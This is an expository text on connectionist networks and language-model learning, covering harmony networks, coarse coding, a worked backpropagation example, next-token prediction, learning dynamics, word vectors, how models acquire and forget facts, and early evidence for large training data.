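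Smolensky's main example was a network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about a simple circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each current, voltage and resistance goes up, goes down or stays the same. Others represent combinations of these changes that the laws of physics allow. A quantity called harmony measures how well a complete set of answers fits the question and the constraints, and the network searches for the set with the highest harmony. With a properly posed question and unlimited time, it always reaches the right answer, as if it contained Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance.

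In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so inconsistent information can make a simple inference program useless. The circuit network instead settles on an answer that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible. If the question gives too little information, the network settles on one of the answers that fit, and as the available time shrinks, its chance of being right falls gradually. Smolensky contrasted this behaviour with the brittleness of symbolic inference.

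Riley and Smolensky built the expertise in this example by hand, so the tolerance of bad input cannot come from learning or from a large amount of data. This supports the group's view that form matters. But the tolerance may not require a network, since a conventional program could score every possible answer by the number of circuit laws it satisfies and choose the best. MYCIN's certainty factors had already made medical rules less abrupt. Smolensky accepted that programmers can soften symbolic systems, but objected that they have to add the machinery for each kind of softness separately.

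Learned constraints can also replace written categories. Members of the group asked people to describe imaginary rooms using 40 features, and set a network's weights from the statistics of the answers. Given a ceiling and an oven as features of a room, the network inferred a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. It had no unit for "kitchen". A typical kitchen was a combination of features with higher harmony than similar combinations, just as a bathroom with a bathtub had higher harmony than one without.

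### Many small changes

To store something new without erasing what a network has already learned, Hinton and colleagues proposed changing a very large number of weights very slightly. Suppose a new pattern changes 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each, always in the direction that helps it. The combined effect on that pattern is 1. For an unrelated pattern, about half of the changes help and half hinder, so they mostly cancel and leave a typical effect of about 0.01. Hinton and colleagues called this a conspiracy effect.

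The same arithmetic suggests why losing a connection should matter little. Cutting one of those 10,000 connections would reduce the new pattern's total by 0.0001, whereas cutting one of the four into a smell unit in the rose network would remove a quarter of its total. But this depends on the weights being fairly equal. In the flying network they are not, and the network fails when the connection from "wings" is cut. Experiments are needed to show whether training spreads knowledge evenly, and the group began them in 1986 by damaging a small reading network.

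Spreading knowledge out also makes it easier to add a new concept. A local scheme needs a spare unit with connections to the right places. Hinton and colleagues imagined a million units, each randomly connected to 10,000 others, where the chance that even one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is only one in a million. A distributed scheme can make a new pattern stable by adjusting the weights of existing units.

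### Precision from imprecise units

Hinton and colleagues showed that units can represent things precisely even when each unit responds to many of them. In their scheme, called coarse coding, each unit responds to any point in a large zone that overlaps with many other units' zones. The combination of active units then identifies a point more precisely than any one unit could.

Suppose a network has 100 units to represent the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. A local scheme divides the square into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with one unit for each. A dot moving straight across the square passes through ten cells, so the network can distinguish ten positions along the line. Coarse coding gives each unit a circular zone with a radius of, say, 0.1, centred on a random point. The dot enters every zone whose centre lies within 0.1 of its path. This strip is 0.2 wide and covers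 a fifth of the square, so it contains about 20 of the 100 centres. The set of active units changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, which makes about 40 changes, ignoring what happens at the edges, and gives about four times the precision of the grid with the same number of units.

In two dimensions, then, accuracy is proportional to n × r, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of their zones. Accuracy here means the number of different activity patterns that occur as the dot moves a standard distance. With more dimensions, the strip becomes a kind of cylinder around the path. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has one dimension fewer than the whole space, so for k dimensions:

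accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1)

Specifying the position and orientation of an edge in space can take six numbers, so k is 6. Doubling the radius then multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. In a local scheme, accuracy grows only with the k-th root of n, so a million units can distinguish ten values along each of the six dimensions, and distinguishing twenty takes 64 million units.

The zones cannot be too large, because when several dots fall within the same zones, the active units no longer show where each dot is. Hinton and colleagues suggested making a zone's diameter about equal to the distance between the items present at one time. Coarse coding therefore helps only in sparse scenes. It also gives neighbouring points similar effects, so it works best when the right response to a point is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This usually holds for positions in space, at least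 at a fine enough scale.

### When shared units give false answers

The relation between a word's spelling and its meaning is a harder case, because words with similar spellings rarely have similar meanings. Hinton and colleagues calculated how well a network could map spelling to meaning using units shared between words, rather than the seemingly natural choice of one unit per word. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of words, such as all the four-letter words that begin with HE. An active unit supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. A feature becomes active only if all the active middle units support it.

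When the network reads "cat", all of that word's features pass this test, because "cat" belongs to every active set. But a feature that has nothing to do with cats can also pass if, by chance, every active set contains some other word that has it. The probability of such a false positive is:

f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

Here p is the proportion of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of middle units that each word activates. Each of the other words in a set lacks the feature with probability 1 − p, and all w − 1 of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^(w−1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that a unit wrongly supports the feature. Raising the result to the power u gives the chance that all the active units do so.

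Suppose that p is 0.01 and w is 20. Each active unit then has a 17% chance of wrongly supporting the feature. If each word activates five units, the chance that all five are wrong is only about 0.00016, and with ten units it is about 0.000000025. With 1,000 possible features of meaning, five units per word produce about one false feature for every six words, and ten produce about one for every 40,000 words. A vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 250 middle units with five active per word and 500 with ten, compared with 1,000 in a local scheme.

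These savings depend on sparse meanings. If each feature belongs to a fifth of all words (p = 0.2), the false-positive rate with sets of 20 words and five active units is 93%.

The basic scheme is also fragile, because a feature that needs the support of every active unit disappears if one connection is missing. Hinton and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold and adding units to offset the extra errors. If a feature needs support from all but one of the active units, the same reasoning gives a false-positive rate of about 0.004 with five units, 25 times the original figure, and about one in a million with ten. A distributed network can therefore tolerate damage if it has enough spare units.

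### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a dot's position with one group of units for its horizontal position and another for its vertical position. This works for a single dot. If there is one dot at the lower left and another at the upper right, the units for left, right, low and high are all active. The same units would be active for dots at the upper left and lower right, so the network doesn't represent which horizontal position goes with which vertical position. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem.

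One solution is to give every combination its own unit. With ten horizontal and ten vertical positions, this takes 100 units instead of 20, and the number grows rapidly as more properties are combined. Coarse coding reduces the number of units by having each respond to a larger, overlapping group of combinations, but it still confuses items that are close together.

The sentence "Chimpanzees like onions" raises the same difficulty. If chimpanzees and onions are alternative patterns over the same units, the network cannot easily represent both at once. Hinton and colleagues suggested using separate groups of units for the one who likes and the thing liked, so that each item's location shows its role. For more complicated structures, they proposed combining an item's pattern with a pattern for its role. Smolensky later formalized this idea using tensor products. An ordinary symbolic program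 avoids the difficulty because it can store each dot's two coordinates together in one record.

### A way to run rules, or a replacement for them?

Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as a way of running symbolic schemes, not as a rival to them. In their account, the network gives these schemes operations that are hard to provide on a conventional computer, such as finding the rule that best fits a situation. A theorist can then use those operations without explaining them each time. Hinton and colleagues also cautioned that symbolic descriptions might capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

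Smolensky made that qualification the centre of his theory. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules consciously, as a beginner in physics does, and that a symbolic program can describe this well. But he thought that perception, fluent speech and expert intuition work differently. He called the level of everyday concepts the conceptual level and placed his networks' units at a subconceptual level beneath it. In his theory, laws stated in terms of concepts approximate the exact laws of the units, just as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics and works well only under certain conditions.

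His coffee example shows why he expected the approximation to fail. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee, but that pattern includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee gives a different pattern. The patterns for coffee have a lot in common, so a rule about coffee would work fairly well. But no single pattern represents coffee in every context, as the symbol "coffee" does in a program.

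The two positions have different consequences for robustness. If Hinton and colleagues are right, an engineer can in principle keep a system of rules and make it robust by running it on a network. If Smolensky is right, a network tolerates bad input because it was never strictly following rules. The circuit network can keep working on contradictory input by violating Ohm's law, but it can also violate the law when it merely runs out of time. Such errors may be acceptable in a model of human intuition but not in a program that checks proofs.

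Smolensky rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs that are already exact and complete, but he did not claim to have ruled it out. He said it would be a "genuine defeat" for his approach if the idea turned out to be true. He aimed to state his hypothesis clearly, and thought substantial evidence was probably at least a decade away. He also considered it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level mental tasks.

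## How a network turns examples into knowledge

Riley and Smolensky could set the weights of their circuit network by hand because physicists had already written down the laws of circuits. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has billions of weights and must handle every subject people write about. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, has to find the weights instead. It measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. The adjustment that corrected the flying network's answer for the Adélie penguin was a crude version of this step.

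### One step, worked out in full

In a network with no hidden units, the delta rule changes each weight by the error times the input that came through that weight, times a small constant called the learning rate. But such networks cannot learn some very simple tasks. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing*, gives the example of a unit that should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If either input alone is enough to turn the unit on, both together push its total even higher, so the unit is on when it should be off. Adding a hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are on, with a strongly negative weight to the output unit, solves the problem.

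Training that hidden unit is harder, because the examples give the right output for the network but not for the hidden unit. Backpropagation deals with this by sending an error signal backwards through the network's weights. It requires units whose activation changes smoothly, so Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the on-off threshold with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. When a unit's activation is o, the slope of this function is o(1 − o), which measures how much a small change in the unit's total would change its activation.

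Suppose a network has one input ("has wings"), two hidden units (A and B), and one output ("flies"). The weights from the input to A and B both start at 0. The weight from A to the output is +2, and the weight from B to the output is −2. The example is a robin, so the input and target are both 1.

1. **Forward pass.** A and B each have a total of 0 and therefore an activation of 0.5. The output's total is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so its activation is also 0.5. The error, defined as half the squared gap from the target, is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125.
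2. **Output signal.** The gap of 0.5 times the output's slope of 0.25 gives an error signal of 0.125.
3. **Backward pass.** Each hidden unit's signal is the output's signal times the weight between them times the hidden unit's own slope. For A this is 0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and for B it is −0.0625.
4. **Update.** Each weight changes by the learning rate, here 1, times the signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. The weights into the output become 2.0625 and −1.9375. The weights into A and B become +0.0625 and −0.0625.

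With the new weights, the output for the robin is 0.531 instead of 0.5, and the error has fallen from 0.125 to 0.110. Training raised the activation of A, which supports the right answer, and lowered the activation of B, which opposes it, although no example contained any information about A or B.

The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many layers the network has, so backpropagation is practical for large networks. It is not guaranteed to find the best weights. In a network without hidden units, the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, and going downhill always leads to the bottom. Hidden units can add smaller dips where training could get stuck, but Rumelhart and colleagues found in simulations that this rarely mattered.

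### Predicting the next word

Supervised training of this kind needs a right answer for every example, and people usually have to supply it. Language models can be pretrained without people supplying answers because any text already contains them. During pretraining, the model reads the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that developers routinely train large models on trillions of tokens.

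The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Suppose "The bird began to" continues with "sing" 70% of the time and "fly" 30% of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. The average loss rises to 0.69 if the model gives them equal probabilities, and to 1.39 if it gives "sing" 0.99 and "fly" 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so training discourages the model from being more confident than the data justify.

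Gradient descent on this loss resembles the delta rule. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The error signal is 1 − p for the token that occurred and −p for every other token, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Backpropagation then carries these signals to all the weights that contributed to the scores.

A model has to learn grammar and facts to lower its loss, even though neither is part of the loss function. It can predict "are" rather than "is" after "The birds on the wire" only if its weights take account of the plural subject, "birds", and ignore the singular noun next to the verb, "wire". Completing "Penguins cannot" requires a fact about penguins, and predicting the final number in Marcus's story about the frogs on a log requires arithmetic. A model could memorise common sentences, but most long passages occur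 only once, and it has to use the same weights for all of them. General patterns lower the loss on passages that the model has never encountered.

The network is trained to match what people wrote, so if most texts on a subject repeat a mistake, repeating it gives the lowest loss. This limit affects everything built on the training.

Networks much smaller than today's also learn categories by predicting words. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* (Huebner and Willits, 2018) trained networks on five million words of speech to children under four. The networks only had to predict words, but their hidden activations came to reflect grammatical and semantic categories. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) followed a language model through training and found that information about parts of speech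 emerged earlier than information about topic.

### Why broad distinctions come first

A simplified network explains part of this order exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives the name of an item and must produce the item's properties. It has one hidden layer, and all its units are linear, meaning they pass on their totals unchanged. The hidden layer does not expand what the network can compute, but it greatly changes how the network learns.

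Their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Replacing the salmon with a robin gives the network a finer distinction to learn, between two birds. Suppose all four items grow, the two birds move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary is yellow, the robin has a red breast, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of items and properties into separate patterns. Each pattern links a contrast among the items to the properties that vary with it, and its strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of √7 (about 2.65). The contrast between plants and animals has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), because two shared properties and all the individual ones contribute to it. The contrast between the robin and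 the canary and the contrast between the oak and the rose each have a strength of 1.

Let a be the strength that the network has learned so far for one pattern. Saxe and colleagues show that if the weights start out very small and the items' input patterns are uncorrelated, each pattern develops independently. The signal for a pattern passes through two layers of weights. If its weight in each layer is w, then a = w². Gradient descent changes the weight in one layer in proportion to the weight in the other and to the part of the pattern still missing:

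T dw/dt = w(s − a)

Here t is time, measured in passes through the examples, and T is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Since a = w², its rate of change is 2w times that of w, which gives:

T da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is tiny, fastest halfway, and slow again as a approaches s. To solve the equation, put everything involving a on one side:

da / [a(s − a)] = (2/T) dt

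Integrating both sides from a small starting value a₀ gives ln[a/(s − a)] − ln[a₀/(s − a₀)] = 2st/T. Solving for a gives:

a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a₀)

The strength s appears in the exponent, so a modest difference in s makes a large difference in timing. With a₀ = 0.001, the network learns half of the plant–animal contrast by time 2.15T, but takes until 3.45T to learn half of the robin–canary contrast.

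| Time, in units of T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal: share learned | 2% | 37% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Robin or canary: share learned | 1% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |
| Output for "the robin is yellow" (correct value 0) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the network wrongly assigns the canary's colour to the robin midway through training, because it can distinguish birds from plants but can barely distinguish the two birds. It corrects the error once it learns to tell them apart. Saxe and colleagues found that their network likewise began to predict that salmon can fly, and then stopped. They compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones, which the children could not have learned from experience. A network's errors on unusual cases therefore need not shrink steadily as training goes on.

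The hidden layer makes the network learn in stages. Without it, a pattern's learned strength is close to s(1 − e^(−t/T)), so all patterns reach the same share of their final strength at the same time, and the network never goes through a phase of predicting that robins are yellow.

Some categories are too weak for a network to learn. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden in a large, noisy table of items and their features. Suppose every member of the category has all of the category's features, and other items have each of those features half the time. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items sharing 40 features is just strong enough to learn. A category of 20 items sharing 20 features has about a third of the strength it needs, so the network cannot distinguish it from chance.

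The formula assumes the patterns are already lined up inside the network, but with random starting weights they are not. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), when the starting weights are very small, the network first aligns with the right contrasts while their strengths and the loss barely change, so it can make progress even when the loss is flat. The strengths then grow one after another.

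### Word vectors from counting

People wrote the table of properties, but language models have only text, so they have to learn the contrasts from which words appear together. The simplest system of this kind is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. It takes pairs of words that occur near each other and mixes in random pairs. It then adjusts the vectors until a calculation separates the real pairs from the random ones. This calculation multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the products and puts the total, x, through the logistic function.

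The best value of x turns out to depend only on counts, as Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved in 2014. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, of which 200 involve "canary" and 1,000 involve "sings". If words fell at random, the two would meet 200 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2 times. Suppose they actually meet 20 times, and that the program uses five random pairs for each real one, so that it gets this pair at random 5 × 0.2 = 1 time. The training pushes x upwards 20 times for each time it pushes downwards, and the two balance when e^x = 20/1, so x is about 3. In general:

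x = ln(actual count / count expected by chance) − ln k

where k is the number of random pairs per real pair. The first term is called pointwise mutual information. If "robin" also appears near "sings", "nest" and "feathers" more often than chance predicts, its vector has to give similar totals with theirs, and so it ends up resembling the vector for "canary".

This result assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair separately. In practice, a vocabulary of 10,000 words may have vectors of only 200 numbers, so the program has to compress the counts. It was unclear which compression it learns until *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solved a close approximation of word2vec exactly. The approximation learns the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence counts one at a time, each following the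 same S-shaped curve as in Saxe's network, until the vectors have no room for more. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to people's names, government and geography, but the hundredth had no clear meaning.

The approximation completed 65.1% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what", compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Compressing the table of pointwise mutual information gave 8.4%, so the result depends on how the vectors are learned as well as on the counts.

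Text also contains the kind of category tree that Saxe and colleagues built into their data. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, began with the observation that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, a hand-built database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird. They proved that, under mild conditions, the strongest contrast in the co-occurrence counts then separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, while weaker contrasts separate smaller branches, such as birds and fish or flowers and trees. They found the predicted arrangement in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. So a network can learn something like WordNet's hierarchy from word co-occurrence, without being given explicit "is a" facts.

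In many language models, the vectors for the months form a circle, with December next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circle to how often two months appear together, which depends mainly on the time between them. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, the circle survived in vectors of moderate length, because many other words vary with the seasons. If "snow" appears near both December and January, it links them even when they never share a sentence. This knowledge is robust because it depends on many weak clues, so losing the most obvious ones does little harm.

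These results concern word pairs, but a language model predicts from whole passages. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the analysis to tables of which words can follow which contexts. They trained a model on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Their theory assumes training can adjust each context's vector freely, but a real model has to compute those vectors from the words. The theory therefore explains which distinctions the data favour, but not how a model computes them.

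### How a language model acquires a fact

Training data contains thousands of examples of a broad category but may contain very few of a single fact, such as where someone was born. Researchers study how models learn such facts by using invented ones, so that they know exactly how often each one appears in training.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of imaginary people with six attributes each, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They trained small transformers on these biographies. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and they learn which earlier words to use for each prediction. To rule out recall of memorised sentences, the researchers tested each person's attributes in wordings the models had not seen for that person.

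Learning went through three phases. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the models were learning which words to attend to. To predict a birthplace, a model has to draw on the person's name, and until it does, the error signals go mostly to irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. As in the linear network, measured performance had stayed flat while the structure needed for later learning was forming.

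A model recalls a fact better the more often the fact appeared in training. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining data, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They reworded each fact many times and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models that had never seen the facts did about as well as guessing. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure added less than the one before. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model can often answer a question about one fact with help from others it has learned. Real facts may therefore need fewer exposures than invented ones, for which the model has no such help.

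Varied wording matters as well as repetition. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one repeated sentence with models trained on restatements, questions and consequences of the same fact. The test questions required using the fact, for example by combining it with another. After repetition of one sentence, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so the answers often contained the right idea but were still wrong. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points.

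Gaber and colleagues found that their models transferred surprisingly little factual knowledge between languages. In a model with 360 million weights trained on English and Arabic, training on a fact in one language was only 0.9% as effective as training on it in the language of the test. With seven billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. To find the cause, they trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different code number in each copy. No facts transferred from one copy to the other.

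As with the chimpanzees and gorillas, learning spreads from one item to another through the active units that their patterns share. Nothing in the training gave the two codes for "bicycle" similar patterns, so they shared few active units. When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share half their vectors, a fact in one copy became worth 82.7% as much as a fact in the other. Translating Arabic word by word into English tokens raised transfer between the real languages to as much as 12.6%.

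### How much the weights can hold

Researchers measure a model's capacity for facts in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which each imaginary person's attributes come to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Researchers train models of different sizes on more and more of these people and measure how many bits each model can recall. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated from experiments of this kind that a model can store about two bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold the attributes of about 42 million such people.

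Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure, 3.6 bits per weight, using random data with no regularities to learn. Their estimate measures how well a model reproduces meaningless sequences, while the lower one measures whether it can recall an attribute from a name. Both imply that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports another group's estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a model with about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

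Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text in growing amounts. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more data, they memorised less of each passage and began to generalise. This is evidence that the amount of data affects the kind of knowledge a network acquires, because once the examples no longer fit in the weights, the network can keep lowering the loss only by storing what they have in common.

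Rare facts have very little influence on a network's weights because gradient descent responds to the average loss across all tokens. Suppose a fact comes up once in a billion tokens, and learning it would raise the probability of the right word from 0.01 to 0.9. That would reduce the loss by 4.5 units each time the fact comes up, or by 0.0000000045 per token on average. A small grammatical improvement that reduces the loss by 0.1 on every twentieth token lowers the average by 0.005, about a million times as much.

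The effect of a single example fades over time. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which Hoyeon Chang and colleagues tracked how a model learned invented facts during pretraining. Each time the model saw a fact, the probability it gave to the right answer rose slightly, then fell back unless the fact appeared again soon enough. The gains from a common fact accumulate because it reappears before the last gain is lost, but the model may have to learn a rare fact almost from scratch each time.

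Giving every fact equal space in the training data is not clearly better than repeating some facts more often. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, since the model could learn from the frequent names where to look. But the model then took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often. It did best when it trained on a small group first and switched to the whole population once it had learned how to use names.

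When the same models began to learn facts about people in the training set, they also began to give confident, wrong attributes for people they had never encountered. They were less confident on average about these unfamiliar people, so their confidence partly reflected whether they had encountered a person, but their answers were still worse than guessing from overall frequencies. These language models showed the confabulation that Hinton and colleagues had described in small memory networks.

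### New learning overwrites old

Shared weights also make it difficult to add knowledge later. In the ape network, the chimpanzee's total fell from 1 to 0.625 while the network learned about gibbons and orangutans. If training continues with only those two, the chimpanzee's total settles at about 0.67, short of the original 1. If training keeps cycling through all three facts, the chimpanzee's total is 0.89 after the second round and 0.98 after the third, and it approaches 1 while the other two totals approach 0. Weights that fit all three facts existed from the start, but training reaches them only if it continues to include the old fact.

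In larger networks the loss can be almost total. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to single digits, then trained it to add two. Within a few rounds of the new training, it lost most of what it had learned about adding one. They called this catastrophic interference, now better known as catastrophic forgetting. People who learn to add two do not forget how to add one, so McCloskey and Cohen saw the result as a serious problem for networks as models of human memory.

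Language models can still lose old knowledge when they are trained on new data. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on new people only, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, so it still drew on the right words. The damage was in the layers that store the associations between names and attributes. A simple network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved in much the same way.

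Pretraining limits forgetting by shuffling the data. Each small step then reflects a mixture of subjects, and old material keeps coming back. Saxe's analysis relies on the same conditions, a random order and a low learning rate. Still, *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model every 20,000 steps and found that it both gained and lost facts throughout pretraining.

Replay, which mixes old examples into later training, helps less than it does in the ape network. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, replay reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial collapse. It also requires keeping the old data and using computing time to train on it again. Zucchet and colleagues think these difficulties help explain why developers seldom use further training to add facts to a finished model.

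## The case for large data over hand-built knowledge

Training needs enormous numbers of examples, and the finished network is hard to update. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because, in a series of comparisons mostly made between 2001 and 2020, more data or a general learning method beat careful human design. However, the comparisons tested different things and do not all support the same conclusion.

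### A billion words

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes an experiment that began with plans for a better grammar checker at Microsoft. Researchers at the time usually compared methods on a million words of text or less. Before designing a cleverer method, Banko and Brill tried giving the existing ones more text.

Banko and Brill trained four learning programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", using the words nearby. They didn't have to label the right answers by hand because well-edited text already contains them, as it does for next-token prediction. They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, literature and other prose, and trained the programs on the first million words, then on the first five million, and so on up to the full billion. They tested the programs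 on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

Average accuracy over ten sets of words kept rising up to a billion words of text, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy on "then" and "than" from 96.2% to 98.8%, which removed two thirds of the errors. Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which removed slightly under half.

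Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compared five learners, one of them trivial. To fill the gap in "taller ___ her", the trivial learner chose the word that had most often appeared between "taller" and "her" in its training data. If that pair was not in the data, it looked up only the word before the gap, and failing that, only the word after. Trained on ten million words, it beat every other learner trained on one million. It was among the best learners when all were trained on a million words but the worst at a billion, so small tests did not reliably show which method would do best on large data.

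They also examined the errors that one learner still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that the training text lacked, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words did not settle the answer. For example, in "evaluate weather reports", "whether" could also follow "evaluate". More text would not fix these errors, because the learner's designers had given it only nearby words to use.

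The results showed that more examples can improve learners that use several quite different forms of knowledge. None of the learners had a hidden layer, so the results did not show an advantage for distributed representations.

### Memorise first

Eight years later, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned such results into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They discussed word counts that Google had released in 2006, taken from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they thought its size outweighed these faults. They also explained why speech recognition and translation had progressed faster than some easier tasks. People transcribe and translate every day, which produces examples of both input and output for a system to learn from, but hardly anyone labels parts of speech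 except for research.

Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to memorise a lot and generalise only where it helped, because in their experience a simple method with plenty of text always beat a sophisticated one with little. One of their examples, a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, worked badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. They also warned against discarding rare events, because together such events are common.

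Writing the knowledge by hand would have cost far too much. One project had spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook in a form a computer could reason with. At that price, encoding the web's trillion pages would have cost $10 quadrillion.

Halevy and colleagues were arguing for large data, however, not for neural networks. They advised researchers to rely on the words people already use and to avoid learned abstractions with no counterpart in language, which is nearly the opposite of Smolensky's view. They also accepted the use of logic, and praised a system that found "kale is high in calcium" and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" on the web and combined them by logical inference.

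Language models have since moved from counting word sequences to learning abstractions, because counts cover too few sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ sequences of five words, and a trillion words of text can contain at most 10¹² of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are meaningful, and for those a model based on counts has to fall back on shorter sequences. A network with similar vectors for "canary" and "robin" can apply what it learned about one to the other.

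### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that search and learning continue to improve as computation grows, and that computation keeps getting cheaper. The gains from adding human knowledge to a program level off over time, and the added knowledge complicates the program in ways that make extra computing power harder to use. Adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program over a single research project because the available computing power hardly changes in that time. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering things and leave out their own discoveries.

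His evidence came from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Marcus objected that most of these are closed tasks. The chess example is also mixed, because the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 combined massive search with a hand-written formula for judging positions. Two other comparisons separate learned from hand-built knowledge more clearly.

The first is the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belonged to. The organisers supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images. Many entrants first converted each image into hand-designed features. Before any learning took place, one entry described by ImageNet (2012) used SIFT, a method for recording the directions and strengths of edges in small patches, and combined the results with colour features into a list of about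 64,000 numbers.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a network of 60 million weights that learned its own features from the pixels. Using only the supplied images, it failed on 16.4% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-placed team. Both teams used the same training images, so the gap reflects how their programs used the data. A version trained with extra images lowered the error to 15.3%. The organisers' later analysis found that the network beat the runner-up in nearly all categories.

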